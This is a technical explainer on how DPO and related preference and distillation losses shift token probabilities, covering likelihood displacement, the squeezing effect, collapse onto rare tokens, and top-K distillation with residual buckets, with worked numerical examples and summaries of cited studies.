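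The chosen answer loses probability when g_w·g_l is greater than ‖g_w‖², and the rejected answer loses probability when g_w·g_l is less than ‖g_l‖². Both therefore lose probability when g_w·g_l is greater than ‖g_w‖² but less than ‖g_l‖². For example, a network with only two weights might have g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1). The squared lengths are then 1 and 5, and the dot product is 2. With C = 1, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by 1 − 2 = −1 nat and the rejected answer's by 2 − 5 = −3 nats, so the margin rises by 2 nats.

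Preference training can make the chosen answer less likely only if the gradients for the chosen and rejected answers point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is longer. If the gradients are equally long, their dot product can't exceed the squared length of the chosen answer's gradient, so the chosen answer's probability can't fall. If the rejected answer's gradient is twice as long, the chosen answer's probability falls whenever their cosine similarity is above 0.5. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer's gradient was often the longer one. Two likely reasons are that the rejected answer has more tokens and a lower probability, both of which tend to lengthen an answer's gradient.

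If the gradient for the chosen answer is larger than the one for the rejected answer, both answers can gain probability, which is a problem when the rejected answer is harmful. Yuan and colleagues saw both answers gain probability in some cases and lose it in others on TL;DR, a dataset of human judgements about summaries. With standard DPO, both log-probabilities tended to fall.

### Why similar answers cause trouble

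The dot product is large when the two answers share many words. If they differ in only one word, somewhere in the middle, their gradients cancel over the shared opening, and the chosen word becomes more likely at the point where they differ. The later words are the same in both answers but follow slightly different prefixes, so DPO pushes their probabilities up after the chosen prefix and down after the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues analyse the case where the model gives these words a higher probability after the chosen prefix. The downward push is then stronger, and if it carries over fully to the chosen prefix, every word after the difference becomes less likely in the chosen answer.

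They tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer gained probability when the answers were "Positive." and "Negative." It lost probability when they were "Positive sentiment." and "Negative sentiment.", and lost more when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement." The gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients of the repeated words were nearly parallel in some cases.

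Razin and colleagues found that training can make the preferred answer less likely even when answers are one token long, contrary to what this suggests. The two analyses differ in which parts of the network can change. A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, and the token's output vector. Yuan and colleagues keep the hidden vector fixed in their one-token theorem, so tokens affect each other only through the softmax. Razin and colleagues let the hidden vector change as well. DPO then moves it in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's, which raises the logit of every token whose output vector points in that direction, whether or not the token is a good answer.

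A simplified example with one-dimensional vectors shows how this can go wrong. Let the output values be 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes", so that larger values mean stronger negation. Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden value by 1 − 2 = −1, away from negation. The logits therefore change by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". If the three probabilities were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they become about 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46. The ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen, as the pair requires, but both answers have become less likely and the probability they lost has gone to "Yes".

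Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply with a single token to indicate whether it agreed. After ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained the model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. It also lists some of the tokens whose probability increased the most.

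| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | " Yes", " yes" | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | " No" | "Yes", " Yes", " yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | " Yes", " yes" | none listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", " No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
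| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", " yes", " Yes" | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", " Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in these pairs. The largest drop, in Llama-3-8B, was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of "yes". When the preferred and rejected tokens were close in meaning, tokens with a different meaning became more likely. The results were similar without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO, a related preference loss.

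Training on many pairs adds another source of displacement. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took a single DPO step on one pair. The chosen answer became more likely, as did an answer similar in meaning, while the rejected answer became less likely and unrelated answers hardly changed. After a single step on a large batch, many of the chosen answers had become less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute part of this to overlap in meaning, because an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of answers in other pairs. Their single-pair result is compatible with that of Razin and colleagues, who kept training on the pair and recorded the lowest probability the chosen answer reached.

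### From refusal to compliance

Razin and colleagues also tested DPO on a safety task, using the instruction-trained models Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, they sampled two answers from the model and used a second model to label each as a refusal or not. They counted a refusal as better than a non-refusal. If both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the better one.

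The models already refused most of these prompts, so in more than 70 per cent of the pairs both answers were refusals. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, but DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. In most pairs, DPO lowered the probability of the rejected refusal, the probability of the preferred refusal fell with it, and harmful answers became more likely. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, also lowered the refusal rate.

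To find the risky pairs in advance, they derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. For each answer, add up the hidden vectors from which the model predicts its tokens, and call the sums H_w and H_l. Then

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This has the same form as the condition for the chosen answer's probability to fall, with sums of hidden vectors in place of the gradients. The exact theory also includes a separate coefficient for each pair of positions. The score sets these coefficients to 1 because most were positive in the models tested. Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training.

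Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by score and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen answers fell more in higher-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of word edits separating the two answers, which earlier work proposing a remedy had linked to displacement, did not predict the fall. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one, which fits the point about gradient length.

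The safety experiments used a version of the score that corrects for length. DPO on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but the refusal rate dropped again beyond that, so the filter has to discard most of the data. Pairs built from answers that a varied set of models wrote and humans labelled needed no filtering, and their chosen answers became more likely during training.

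### The squeezing effect

The gradient condition determines whether the chosen answer becomes less likely, but not which answers gain probability. Ren and Sutherland tracked several kinds of answer during DPO, including paraphrases of both answers in each pair, and found that all of them became less likely. They use what they call the squeezing effect to explain where the probability went.

Because of the softmax, pushing down a token r with a unit step on the logits changes r's own logit by p(r) − 1 and the logit of every other token v by p(v). The other logits rise in proportion to their tokens' current probabilities. In the email opening again, "Hello", "Hi", "Dear" and everything else have probabilities p = (0.60, 0.30, 0.09, 0.01). Pushing down the fourth token changes the logits by (0.60, 0.30, 0.09, −0.99), and the probabilities become about (0.683, 0.253, 0.062, 0.002). "Hello" gains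 0.083, of which less than 0.008 comes from the rejected token and the rest from "Hi" and "Dear", which nobody had marked as wrong.

For a small step, the log-probability of another token v changes at the rate

p(v) − ( Σ p(u)² − p(r) )

so a token gains only if its probability exceeds the expression in brackets. In the example this threshold is 0.448, and only "Hello" is above it. If the rejected token is "Hello" itself, the threshold is −0.142 and every other token gains. A unit step then gives about (0.439, 0.442, 0.108, 0.011). Rejecting a likely answer therefore spreads probability over the alternatives, while rejecting one that the model would hardly ever write concentrates it on the model's favourite. The threshold also rises as the distribution becomes more peaked, so confident models squeeze more.

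Off-policy preference data often contain rejected answers that the model already gives low probability, because other models or people wrote them. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports squeezing in models that take images as well as text. It attributes the effect to DPO not sufficiently suppressing the gradients from "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates well from the chosen ones.

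In a real preference pair, the chosen answer's gradient partly offsets the squeeze. If the logits can move independently, it offsets the squeeze completely at the first token where the answers differ. Squeezing therefore starts at later tokens in the rejected answer, and it affects other text because all positions share the same weights.

Ren and Sutherland looked for this effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. For each chosen answer, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's top-ranked token at every position. During eight passes of DPO, this total rose from −113 to −63 nats. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers themselves by only 40 nats, from −130 to −90. The top-ranked tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and they suggest that the model's growing confidence in these tokens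 could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and derives a score for finding harmful tokens before each update.

A soft target has no term of this kind. The forward KL weights each token's log-probability by the teacher's q(v), which is never negative, so a token loses probability only because others gain it. Suppose the teacher assigns zero probability to the fourth token above and keeps the others in the same proportions, so q = (0.606, 0.303, 0.091, 0). The logit gradient is then about (−0.006, −0.003, −0.001, 0.010), so the probability of "Hi" rises slightly instead of falling by a sixth. Reverse KL can push down a token the student has sampled, but the push disappears once the student's distribution matches the teacher's. Under either KL, training at one position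 can still change probabilities at another through shared weights. If this takes a token below its target at a position in the training data, the loss pulls it back up.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss, which gives g_w more weight than g_l. If the ratio of the two weights is k, the log-probabilities in the two-weight example change by k − 2 for the chosen answer and 2k − 5 for the rejected one. The chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely when k is between 2 and 2.5. Above 2.5 both become more likely, and above 3 the margin shrinks. Yuan and colleagues suggest setting k to the ratio of the gradients' lengths, ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, which is 2.24 here and always falls within the right range. If the added loss has a fixed weight, k grows during training, because DPO's own gradient shrinks as the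 margin grows and the added loss's gradient does not shrink with it.

DPO-Positive uses the same loss as DPO unless the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the base model. In that case, it subtracts a penalty inside the σ function equal to a constant λ times the drop in the answer's log-probability, in nats, and k is 1 + λ/β. In the runs on TL;DR, the chosen answers became steadily more likely under DPO-Positive and three other losses with a likelihood term. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding a likelihood term to DPO prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs by CHES score raised refusals further.

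Another option is to draw both answers from the model itself. The rejected answer is then one the model was reasonably likely to write, which makes squeezing much less likely, as the email example shows. Kim and colleagues add that DPO gives no direct signal about answers absent from the data, and recommend repeated rounds in which the improved model writes new pairs. But the failed safety training also used the model's own answers. A model that usually refuses will usually produce two refusals, so this remedy can reduce squeezing while making the answers more alike. Developers who sample their own pairs still need to check that the two answers differ in the way they care about.

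Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO begins. It may seem odd to teach the model the rejected answer first, but pushing down an answer that has become likely squeezes less. The other answers they tracked then fell more slowly during DPO, and the model's top-ranked tokens gained confidence more slowly. They compared the resulting model with one fine-tuned only on chosen answers, using ChatGPT and Claude 3 as judges:

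| Passes of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge (%) | Win rate, Claude as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

The benefit appears only after DPO, as the explanation predicts, but its size depends heavily on the judge. The method suits data where both answers are reasonable. If the rejected answers are dangerous, the first stage teaches the model to produce them, and DPO then has to undo this.

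Preference training should separate two answers less strongly when they are nearly equal in quality. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) gives an example in which a reward model scores the chosen answer at 0.95 and the rejected one at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO uses only the ranking and tends to make both good answers less likely. Lan's method, MaPPO, uses prior knowledge about the rewards to re-weight the rejected answer. It improved results on three common tests of answer quality, including AlpacaEval 2.0.

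### Side effects when the chosen answer holds steady

A likelihood term protects the answers it trains on, but other answers can still get worse. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 549 pairs about company filings, using DPO with an added likelihood term. The DPO part averaged log-probabilities over each answer's tokens instead of summing them. About two thirds of the pairs matched a long analytical answer with a shortened copy that lacked its figures, dates and section references, and the rest matched the right software tool with a wrong one. Yuan ran the training with eight random seeds and fixed the analysis plan before seeing the results from six of them.

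The chosen answers ended almost exactly as likely as they had started, and at least 96 per cent of the margin came from the rejected answers becoming less likely. The final gap was about 14 nats per token, so the average rejected token became about a million times less likely relative to the starting model. That gap was measured with the weights rounded to 4 bits, as they were in training. With unrounded base weights, it was about 6 nats per token.

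Yuan then tested three tasks with strict output formats, on prompts that did not appear in training:

| Task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Change in correct answer's log-probability (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a passage | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call | 98.8 | 95.2 | −1.04 |
| Assign one of five labels | 93.8 | 63.6 | −1.47 |

On the labelling task, every seed lost between 17 and 45 points of accuracy. Some errors were invented labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, which peaked partway through training and then declined. Wrong choices among the five valid labels kept increasing on average. The correct answer's log-probability is only a rough guide to the loss of accuracy. It fell by a similar amount on the tool-call task, where accuracy dropped by only 3.5 points, possibly because a tool call has a more rigid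 structure that leaves fewer places for a mistake.

The study doesn't establish that the rejected answers caused the damage. Yuan never trained without the likelihood term, which also changes the weights and pulls the model towards long prose, while the labelling task requires a bare label. More than a quarter of the loss of ability on that task had occurred after 20 of the 180 steps, and some of that may be due to starting at the full learning rate. The results also come from one small model, mostly artificial pairs and three tasks. They do show that a model can lose much of its ability elsewhere while the likelihood of the chosen answers stays steady.

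### When displacement is harmless

Many models follow instructions better after DPO training. Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is often benign and needs no remedy in ordinary instruction training. This is plausible for long answers. An answer with a log-probability of −42 nats has less than one chance in a billion billion of appearing word for word, so losing another 10 nats hardly affects what users see. Even a large fall is harmless if the probability goes to equally good answers, as it did when Llama-3-8B moved from "Yes" to other spellings of it.

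Yuan found a similar case on the extraction task. Partway through training, exact matching with the reference answers gave an average accuracy of 62 per cent, which looked like a collapse. Most of the supposed errors were answers such as "1" where the reference had "Item 1". Counting these as correct raised the average to 99 per cent.

Whether a fall in the chosen answer's likelihood is a problem also depends on where the answer came from. If annotators compared two drafts from a model still in training, the preferred draft may be mediocre, and there is no strong reason to make it more likely. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with expert demonstrations and answers from a stronger model, which the trained model should learn to produce. Making those answers less likely works against the purpose of the training, especially in mathematics or programming, where small changes can turn a correct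 answer into a wrong one.

The risk is greatest when both answers share an important property that the likely replacements lack. The clearest case is a pair of refusals to a dangerous request, because the main alternative to refusing is complying. Tasks with only a few valid outputs also leave little room for harmless replacements. Developers can't distinguish these cases from benign ones by the preferred answer's log-probability alone, so they have to sample from the trained model and check what it now writes.

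## What happens to low-probability tokens?

DPO uses log-probabilities, and dividing a probability by ten lowers its logarithm by 2.3 nats whether it starts at 0.5 or at 0.00001. Only the drop from 0.5 noticeably changes what the model writes, but if the token belongs to a rejected answer, both drops add the same 2.3 nats to the margin. A KL divergence weights each token's log-ratio by a probability, so changes among tokens that are very unlikely under both models barely affect it.

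### Large margins from tiny changes

Suppose a rejected answer contains a token to which the base model gives a probability of 10⁻⁴, and training lowers this to 10⁻⁸. The margin gains log(10⁻⁴/10⁻⁸), or 9.2 nats. If nothing else in the two answers changes and β is 0.1, the loss falls by half, from 0.69 to 0.34. If the other tokens share the freed probability in proportion, the forward KL from the base model at that position is

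0.0001 · 9.21 + 0.9999 · log(0.9999/0.99999999) ≈ 0.0008 nats

The base model would have produced this token about once in every 10,000 times it reached this position, so users would hardly notice its absence. Raising a chosen token from 0.30 to 0.60 adds only 0.69 nats to the margin and 0.18 nats of KL. The change in the tail therefore yields about 11,000 nats of margin per nat of KL, compared with about 4 for the change to the chosen token. A preference loss can fall a long way while ordinary output stays almost the same. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that the curvature of the logarithm amplifies the effect of the rejected answer, which can dominate training.

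DPO's gradient also acts strongly on low-probability tokens. At the start of training with β at 0.1, the gradient on the rejected token's own logit is almost exactly 0.05. A soft target that gives the token an even lower probability produces a gradient of at most 0.0001, which is 500 times smaller.

Reinforcement learning on sampled answers has the same imbalance. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) shows that unlikely sampled tokens produce larger gradients than likely ones and tend to dominate the updates. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) confirms this for Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO on nearly on-policy text. When the text was more off-policy, likely tokens dominated instead, because GRPO, unlike DPO, clips the update for tokens whose probability has changed too much since sampling.

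*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes weakening the push on a rejected answer that has already become unlikely. The method can detect this from the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, but that average can hide a single very unlikely token. With nine tokens at 0.9 and one at 10⁻⁴, the geometric mean is still 0.36. The method can therefore use a low quantile of the token probabilities instead, although it still reduces the push on the whole answer.

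The same arithmetic limits what a drift measurement can be used to prove. Suppose a token rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ at every position. The forward KL is only 0.001 nats per token, but about a quarter of 300-token answers will now contain the token at least once. The reverse KL is 0.011 nats, so it is more sensitive to tokens that have appeared. Forward KL is more sensitive to tokens that have vanished, with 0.0008 nats in the earlier example against 0.0001 for reverse KL. Averaging can also hide damage at individual positions, since a mean of 0.001 nats over 1,000 positions could come from a KL of 1 nat at just one of them. Measurements on answers written by the base model also include few positions that follow an unlikely token.

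### When a very unlikely token takes over

These examples change one token's probability at a time. A real network computes all the logits at a position from the same hidden vector, so lowering the logits of rejected tokens also changes the logits of tokens that appear in neither answer. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *ECHO* that this can leave a model endlessly repeating a token that its base model would almost never write.

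Their main loss is not DPO. It scores each answer by its average log-probability per token and makes no comparison with the base model. For two answers with scores s_w and s_l, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · (s_w − s_l) )

For a longer ranked list, the loss compares the best answer with all the others, then the second best with those below it, and so on. The first experiment used 5,383 lists of four answers about driving situations, ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. β was 0.12 for most of the lists.

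Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on these lists with a LoRA adapter for 504 steps, or three passes over the data. On 600 new lists, the trained model scored the best answer highest 99.5 per cent of the time, but almost every text it wrote degenerated into repeating the token "textt". To see where the probability had gone, they fed rejected answers through both models, compared the predictions at every position, and found that "textt" had received 89 per cent of the probability that other tokens had lost.

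The researchers repeated the training with 17 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 collapsed within six times the original number of steps. Twelve of these settled on a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Of the three that did not collapse, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B were trained for at most three times the original number of steps. Only Llama-3.2-3B completed six times the original number without collapsing, although the log-probability of its rejected answers fell by more than 30 nats per token. Llama-2-7B also collapsed when they trained all its weights instead of an adapter.

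The tokens that took over had typically started 17 to 39 nats below the base model's most likely token, which had therefore been at least 24 million times as likely. The squeezing effect does not explain their rise, because it moves probability to tokens that are already likely.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues subtracted the base model's final hidden vector from the trained model's at each position and averaged the differences. They found a large shift in almost the same direction everywhere. The shifts for individual rejected answers had a median cosine similarity above 0.97 with their overall mean, and the shifts for chosen and rejected answers had a similarity of 0.83 to 0.996 with each other. Adding a fixed vector to every hidden vector changes each token's logit by a fixed amount, the dot product of the added vector and the token's output vector. Tokens whose output vectors point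 along the shift therefore get higher logits whatever the text.

A ranking loss barely changes when a shift lowers the scores of both the chosen and rejected answers, because it depends only on the differences between scores. In one collapsed Llama-2 model, the shift alone lowered the chosen answers' average log-probability by 14.5 nats per token and the rejected answers' by 15.2. This made both millions of times less likely per token but improved the difference between them by only 0.7 nats.

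### Testing the cause of the collapse

Li and colleagues split each change in the hidden vector into the shared shift and a remainder specific to that position. When they added only the shift to the base model, the collapse token became the top prediction at nearly every position of the rejected answers. Adding only the remainder rarely had this effect.

Next, the researchers added the shift to an untrained copy of the base model while it generated new text, and the collapse token dominated on every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length did not cause a collapse. When they removed the part of the shift towards the collapse token, the model collapsed onto a different one. The result of this test partly follows from arithmetic, since any vector that raises one logit far enough makes that token dominate.

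Partly removing the shift from a collapsed model gives better evidence that it caused the damage. The researchers subtracted half of the shift's effect on the logits while the collapsed Llama-2 model was writing. The share of degenerate answers on 60 held-out prompts fell from 100 per cent to zero, and the chosen answers regained 8.7 nats of log-probability per token. Suppressing only the token "textt" left 22 per cent of answers degenerate because a rare Cyrillic token took its place. The repaired model wrote normal text but did not use the required answer format, which it had never learned.

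In the last test, Li and colleagues changed the training itself by subtracting the shift from the hidden vectors before computing the rejected answers' part of the loss, so that a larger shift no longer lowered the rejected scores. This prevented the collapse on the Llama-2 driving data, but it did not guarantee good writing. In a similar run on UltraFeedback pairs, a reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the base model's on only 20 per cent of prompts.

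A token can rank first only where the shift raises its logit by more than the gap between it and the base model's top token. Across 510 snapshots of training runs, no collapse token ranked first at a majority of positions before its median gain exceeded its median gap. Exceeding the gap was not sufficient, however. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gain for the ordinary word fragment "e" reached 2.75 times the gap, but the trained model ranked "e" first at only 29 per cent of positions.

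Even with a loss that protects the chosen answer's likelihood, one rare token still received 71 to 81 per cent of the lost probability after three times the original training on Llama-2. This held for an added fine-tuning loss, DPO-Positive's penalty and a related regularizer. With the fine-tuning loss, however, only 2 per cent of samples were degenerate. Li and colleagues observed that such a loss can push the collapse to positions after the end of the answer, where it has no effect. They had more success when they combined the hidden-vector correction and the fine-tuning loss with penalties on the shift's length or its effect on the logits. With this combination, no token received more than 20 per cent of the lost probability in four base models trained for up to three times the original steps, and accuracy on new pairs stayed between 94 and 96 per cent.

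### Why ordinary DPO did not collapse

A pair's gradient weight falls to about 1 per cent of its starting value when the scaled margin reaches 5. For the per-token loss with β at 0.12, that takes a difference of 5/0.12, or about 42 nats per token. DPO with β at 0.1 needs a margin of 50 nats over the whole answer, or about 0.3 nats per token for the UltraFeedback answers, which averaged 182 tokens. SimPO, another preference loss, averages over tokens like the per-token loss but uses a larger β and a target margin, and its gradient weight becomes similarly small at about 2.4 nats per token.

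Li and colleagues compared these losses by training Llama-2-7B on the same UltraFeedback pairs. In the table, "1×" means three passes over the data, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the base model's.

| Loss | Training | Push fades at (nats per token) | Lost probability going to one token (%) | Degenerate samples (%) | Win rate (%) |
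|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 97 | 99 | 25 |
| Per-token ranking with reference model | 3× | 42 | 89 | 99 | 17 |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 7 |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 3× | 2.4 | 27 | 80 | 7 |
| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 68 |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 66 |

DPO did not collapse in any of these runs. Its comparison with the base model does not explain this, because the per-token loss collapsed even with that comparison. SimPO collapsed only in long runs that trained all the weights of a base model without instruction training. Even in the shorter SimPO runs, the models produced strings of unrelated words, which counts of repeated phrases did not detect. With its published settings and an instruction-trained starting checkpoint, SimPO did not collapse even at 3×, but its win rate against that checkpoint fell from 63 per cent at 1× to 34 per cent at 3×.

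A shared shift can also occur without preference training. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on the chosen driving answers alone, for three times the original number of steps, the shift pointed in nearly the same direction for chosen and rejected answers. Its length was 56, compared with 92 in the collapsed run. But it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4, far too little to close a gap of 17 nats.

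The distance at which the push fades probably isn't the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also ran DPO with β as low as 0.0003, where the same formula gives a distance of about 90 nats per token, but only losses that averaged over tokens raised a token's gain above its initial gap. Training may also have too few steps to reach a long distance. Most of the comparisons started from base models without instruction training, and outside the main settings each used a single random seed. They are therefore a reason for caution about averaging over tokens with a small β, but they don't show that DPO at its usual settings destroys a model.

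Accuracy at ranking new pairs did not reveal the damage. Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, runs with higher accuracy tended to have lower win rates, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Because the runs used several losses, this correlation does not show that better ranking causes worse writing.

### Stray probability under forward KL

At any position in the training data, a soft target strongly pushes down a token that dominates the student's distribution but has almost no probability under the teacher. If the student gives the token 0.9 and the teacher gives it 10⁻⁸, the forward-KL gradient on its logit is about 0.9. The gradient is much weaker when the student gives such tokens only a little probability. Suppose that at each position the student puts 1 per cent of its probability on tokens to which the teacher gives only 10⁻⁶ in total. The forward KL is then only about 0.01 nats per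 position (the reverse KL is about 0.08), but a 300-token answer sampled from the student would very likely contain at least one of these tokens.

This stray probability remains at the optimum only if the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Suppose a teacher writes "San Diego" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half, and the student cannot make its second word depend on the first. Under forward KL, the best such student gives each first word and each second word a probability of 0.5, so it writes "San Angeles" or "Los Diego" half the time. Under reverse KL, the best student always writes the same real name. The minimum divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, in both cases.

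*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) made this argument for reverse KL when distilling large language models into smaller ones. Its students, from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families, consistently outperformed those trained with standard distillation on instruction following. The method also trained on text sampled mostly from the student and added a loss on ordinary pre-training text, so the improvement cannot be credited to reverse KL alone. Piskorz and colleagues later found that forward KL worked well on text from either the teacher or the student, which suggests that spreading into the tail is not always a serious problem. Reverse KL does not safeguard the whole tail either, because it can stay low even when the student matches the less likely tokens poorly (*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, 2026).

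### Keeping only the most likely tokens

Matching a full distribution requires storing it or running the teacher again. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing full distributions for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. Developers therefore often keep only the teacher's K most likely tokens. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports that this discards little probability in written-out reasoning. Over about 905 million positions, the top 15 tokens held at least 99 per cent of the teacher's probability at 93.4 per cent of positions. The paper cautions that this figure alone does not show that the student's writing will be unaffected.

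The simplest method sets the teacher's other probabilities to zero. If Q is the total probability of the kept tokens, the forward-KL gradient on the logits becomes

Kept token: Q · p(v) − q(v)

Any other token: Q · p(v)

The second expression is always positive, so training pushes the probability of every discarded token towards zero. The kept tokens end up at q(v)/Q instead of q(v). In the email example, the teacher gives "Hello" 0.50, "Hi" 0.40, "Dear" 0.09 and everything else 0.01. If the developer keeps only the top two, Q is 0.90 and the student learns 0.56 for "Hello", 0.44 for "Hi" and zero for the rest. A soft target truncated this way lowers the probability of tail tokens much as a hard target does.

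Anshumann and colleagues measured the harm by training 300-million-parameter students on web text with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. Calibration error is the gap between the confidence of the model's predictions and how often they are right.

| Target | Tokens stored per position | Loss on web text (nats per token) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text alone, no teacher | none | 2.81 | 1.2 |
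| Top K | 12 | 2.87 | 4.7 |
| Top K | 50 | 2.80 | 2.2 |
| Top K | 300 | 2.76 | 1.5 |
| Top K with a residual bucket | 50 | 2.77 | 0.4 |
| Random draws from the teacher | about 12 | 2.75 | 0.8 |
| Full distribution | all | 2.75 | 0.7 |

Distillation on only the top 12 tokens was worse than no distillation. Its gradient was 2.4 times as long as the full-distribution gradient and pointed 58 degrees away from it. The bias had less effect on some measures of ability. In a larger experiment with a 3-billion-parameter student, top-12 distillation again gave a worse loss than ordinary training (2.50 against 2.37), but its average score on four language-understanding tests was one point higher. The top-12 student scored lower when another model graded its answers to instructions.

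Their remedy is to draw tokens at random from the teacher's full distribution. Fifty draws give about 12 different tokens, and each draw adds 0.02 to that token's target probability. A rare token is usually not drawn, but its target is right on average. The resulting gradient differed in direction from the full distribution's gradient by only 4 degrees. If a developer reused the same draws for many passes over a small dataset, a rare token drawn once would keep a target of at least 0.02 on every pass. Pre-training on a large corpus mostly avoids this because it rarely trains on the same position twice.

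Another common method rescales both distributions over the kept tokens so that each adds up to one. This removes the downward push but also means the loss does not constrain the total tail probability. Suppose the email student gives "Hello" 0.05, "Hi" 0.04 and all other tokens 0.91. Rescaling turns the first two into 0.56 and 0.44, which match the teacher's rescaled values, so the loss is zero even though the student writes one of these words only 9% of the time.

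Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, prove that the rescaled loss has no gradient with respect to the total tail probability. In their off-policy runs, the student's tail probability drifted away from the teacher's, whereas full-vocabulary training moved it slightly closer. Adding ordinary cross-entropy on the training text cut the gap to about a quarter. They conclude that truncation matters, but less than the choice of teacher and student. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that rescaling also raises tail probability when the student writes the text. Its correction improves accuracy, but by less when K is larger or the two models are closer in ability, as they are in self-distillation.

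### One bucket for the rest

The correction is to add the discarded tokens' probabilities together and treat the total as one extra token, usually called a residual bucket. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives the loss for the teacher's top 20 tokens:

L = −Σ q(v) · log p(v) − q_rest · log p_rest

The sum covers the kept tokens, and q_rest and p_rest are the teacher's and student's total probabilities for all the others. Kept tokens then get the same gradient as with the full distribution, p(v) − q(v), and the student's p_rest has to match q_rest. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), this constraint on the total is the difference from rescaling.

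The bucket loss does not constrain how the student divides probability among the tail tokens. Suppose the email loss keeps "Hello" and "Hi", and the student matches the teacher on both. The teacher's bucket holds 0.10, with 0.09 on "Dear" and 0.01 on the other tail tokens. A student that puts 0.01 on "Dear" and 0.09 on the others has the same bucket total, so its bucket loss is at the minimum. The full forward KL is 0.09 · log 9 − 0.01 · log 9, or about 0.18 nats. In general, the bucket loss leaves out the teacher's tail probability multiplied by the KL within the tail.

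It can even push a tail token in the wrong direction. If the student gives "Hello" 0.45, "Hi" 0.35, "Dear" 0.05 and everything else 0.15, its bucket total is 0.20, twice the teacher's. The loss therefore lowers the logits of all the tail tokens, including "Dear", which is already below the teacher's 0.09. For any tail token, the bucket gradient is

p(v) · (1 − q_rest/p_rest)

so its sign is the same for every token in the tail. A student that starts with the wrong proportions gets no direct correction. In self-distillation, the student starts with the teacher's weights, so its tail proportions are likely to be nearly right already.

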